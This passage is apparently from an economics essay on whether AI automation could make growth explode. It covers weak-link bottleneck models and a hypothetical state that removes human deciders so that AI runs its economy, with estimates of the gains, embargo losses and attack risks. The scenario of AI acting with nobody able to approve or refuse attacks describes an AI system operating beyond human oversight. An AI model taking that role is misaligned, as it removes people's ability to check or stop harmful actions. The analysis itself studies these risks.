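The formula doesn't predict how soon machines will take over more tasks. To estimate the pace, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how automated each one was in each decade. For American business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

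In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, better machines raise output, which funds more research, which produces better machines. In a January 2026 draft, this loop made output 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. They warned that these numbers were very preliminary and would change, mainly because the automation rate came from ChatGPT.

Their March draft lowered the estimated gain by 2060 to 13%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May (Jones, 2026), shows 15%, apparently for the same year. An error in ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate could matter far more than these revisions. In the main estimate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If the true automation rate is half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, which might leave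 little to drive the acceleration.

Jones and Tonetti also ran a version in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income then becomes infinite before 2060, which could not happen in a real economy. If 5% of tasks always needed people, unlimited automation of the rest would multiply output by only about 3.6. Growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

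### What would make growth explode?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little about AI. It assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas firms have good reason to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Suppose that two tasks each account for half of all costs and σ is 1/2. Making one task unlimited doubles total output, as does doubling both. Once one is unlimited, tripling the other triples the total. Research that modestly improves the weak link can therefore raise output a great deal.

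Coey also suggests that the model count AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow much faster than the human population, and allow AI to help people with tasks it cannot do alone. The current model assigns each task to either a machine or a person, but AI that made a nurse or a negotiator three times as productive would relieve a weak link without replacing anyone. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

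Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the model's structure but expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. An economy doubles in about six years at 13% and in less than three at 30%. On this view, σ matters little once people are no longer the weak links, and energy or something else becomes the limit.

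That would be a sharp break with the past, when machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. To go from doing 81% of tasks in 2023 to 99% in 2030, they would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year. Bayesian Investor replies that the historical data end in 2023 or earlier, so they miss recent progress in general-purpose AI. But its evidence is mostly about mental work, and it assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes for at least several decades.

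Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a more optimistic result in a 2026 paper on automating AI research. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, report that growth can explode in that model despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar threshold. Unless some tasks always need people, growth eventually explodes if

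(h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

is greater than one. Here h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's current growth rate. With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and g at 3%, the result is 0.98. An x of 1.75% would be enough to reach one, so a small error in ChatGPT's estimate could decide whether growth explodes at all. An explosion can still take a long time. In the computer-industry version, x is about 4% and the result is about two, but it takes around 40 years for machines to remove the weak links.

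Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces the historical automation rate with one that depends on investment. Investors fund chips and research, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and some of the extra output funds more chips. Automation can therefore speed up whenever investors expect it to be profitable. Users can choose how much computing power full automation requires, how well tasks substitute for one another, and whether a fixed resource such as land limits growth.

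The model does not distinguish between manual and mental tasks, and it leaves out shortages of training data. It also assumes a planner who invests for everyone's benefit, so we can learn little from it about rival states. It differs from Jones and Tonetti mainly on whether enough computing power will automate the remaining tasks.

The economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that an economy run without human deciders would outgrow the others. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) describes his argument that AI could do any human task with enough computing power. Machines would eventually do all the *bottleneck work*, the tasks that must expand or become ever more valuable for output to keep growing. Wages would then settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and people's share of total income would approach zero.

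Bara objects that physical tasks may need far more computing power than mental ones, and that AI may never be able to do some of them. In his example, physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as mental work, and the supply grows by 22% a year. AI could then take over all the mental work after about 12 years and all the physical work after about 92. If the supply doubled every year, these times would fall to about three and 27 years. The example leaves out the time it would take to build the robots.

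### When do human decisions become the weak link?

The critics expect faster growth because of better AI and robots, but an augmented rival would have these too. The defector's additional gain from removing human deciders depends on how much human decisions hold back the rest of the economy. Suppose these decisions account for 10% of all costs in an augmented economy, including the cost of machines that stand idle while waiting for them. The table shows total output for a σ of 1/2, relative to the augmented economy's present output, which is set to 1.

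| Supply of everything except decisions | People decide as much as now | People decide ten times as much | AI decides without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 10 times as much | 5.3 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 100 times as much | 9.2 | 53 | 111 |

At first, removing the human deciders raises output by 11%, about as much as five years of growth at 2%. With a σ of 0.3, the gain is only about 5%. If the AI makes worse decisions that waste a tenth of output, the 11% gain disappears.

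The defector's lead becomes very large if everything else becomes plentiful while people make no more decisions than they do now. In the last row, the defector produces 12 times as much as a rival whose people have not sped up. If the rival's people each handle ten times as many decisions, the defector produces twice as much. If they each handle a hundred times as many, the defector's lead falls back to 11%. The augmented economy therefore has to keep raising its supervision ratio as machines take over other work.

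Its people could also choose only the goals and hand over every other decision. A government must decide how much to spend on hospitals and the army, but it does not have to do so a hundred times as often when the country is a hundred times as rich. Such decisions would probably never slow growth much, even in the critics' fastest scenarios.

More automation may also change what an economy invents. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms that automate a small part of their research try more radical ideas. If they automate much more, rivals may replace their inventions so quickly that radical ideas are no longer profitable, and firms turn to smaller improvements. Growth can still rise because inventions come more often, but it can also fall.

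An economy that grows faster still needs time to overtake the others. If a state with 20% of the world's output grew by 10% a year and the others grew by 3%, it would need about 21 years to match all of them combined. If it grew by 30% a year instead, it would need about six. A state with 1% of the world's output would need about 70 years at 10% and 20 years at 30%. Rivals would have plenty of time to see what was working and copy it.

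### Buying what the economy lacks

The defector does not have to remove every weak link itself. It can sell what it has in abundance, such as software and engineering designs, and buy minerals, machines or human services from others. One of Jones's examples of a weak link is the chipmaking machines that the Dutch company ASML builds, which a state may be able to buy even if it cannot build them.

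However, a large seller can push down its own prices. Suppose digital services earn 10% of the world's income, and the defector makes them ten times as plentiful. If σ is 1/2, world output rises by about 10%, but the services' share of income falls to about 1%. Most of the benefit goes to buyers and the owners of whatever is still scarce. A small state avoids this problem because its sales hardly affect the world price, but it starts further behind.

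Trade also requires partners willing to sell. They might refuse because they fear the defector's growing power, or because they distrust a state in which nobody is responsible for decisions. The table shows how an economy's total output changes with the supply of an input that makes up 2% of costs.

| Supply of the input | Effect if σ = 0.5 | Effect if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | +2% | +0.9% |
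| Doubled | +1% | +0.7% |
| Halved | −2% | −3% |
| Cut by 90% | −15% | −51% |
| Cut by 99% | −66% | −95% |

These loss estimates are for an economy in which nobody finds a substitute, draws on reserves or moves workers from other tasks, so they fit the first weeks of an embargo better than the years that follow. Even so, a defector that gained 11% by removing its human deciders could lose more than that if its partners stopped selling it one essential input.

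### Damage can come sooner than growth

Jones argues that the same weak links that delay the benefits of AI may bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker can stop the whole chain by breaking one link. Conversable Economist gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle. Strengthening every other part would not have saved it.

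Jones gives the examples of an attacker using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A country needs banks, factories, power and working computers to grow, but an attacker may need to break only one of them. So a defector might be able to harm its rivals years before it could outgrow them.

An attack can harm a rival without giving the defector a lasting lead. If an attack cut a service that accounts for 2% of costs by 90% for a month, the rival would lose about 1.3% of the year's output if σ is 1/2, and about 4% if σ is 0.3. Engineers could then restore the service. The defector might also lose customers, or shut down a payment system that it uses itself. A virus released from a laboratory could do far worse and more lasting damage, but it could also spread to the defector's own population.

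An augmented state with the same AI could carry out most of the same attacks. The defector is more dangerous mainly because nobody has to approve an attack or can refuse to carry it out, so it might also start one by mistake. It may also be more fragile. If copies of one model run its banks, power stations and railways, a single flaw could make them all fail at once, and few experienced people would be left to take over.

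Rivals can reduce the danger by protecting their own weak links. Jones thinks the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion on AI safety, about a third of one per cent of its yearly output. Spare capacity would also help. In the example of the 90% cut, a backup that kept half of the service running would reduce the loss of output from 15% to 2% if σ is 1/2, and from 51% to 3% if σ is 0.3.
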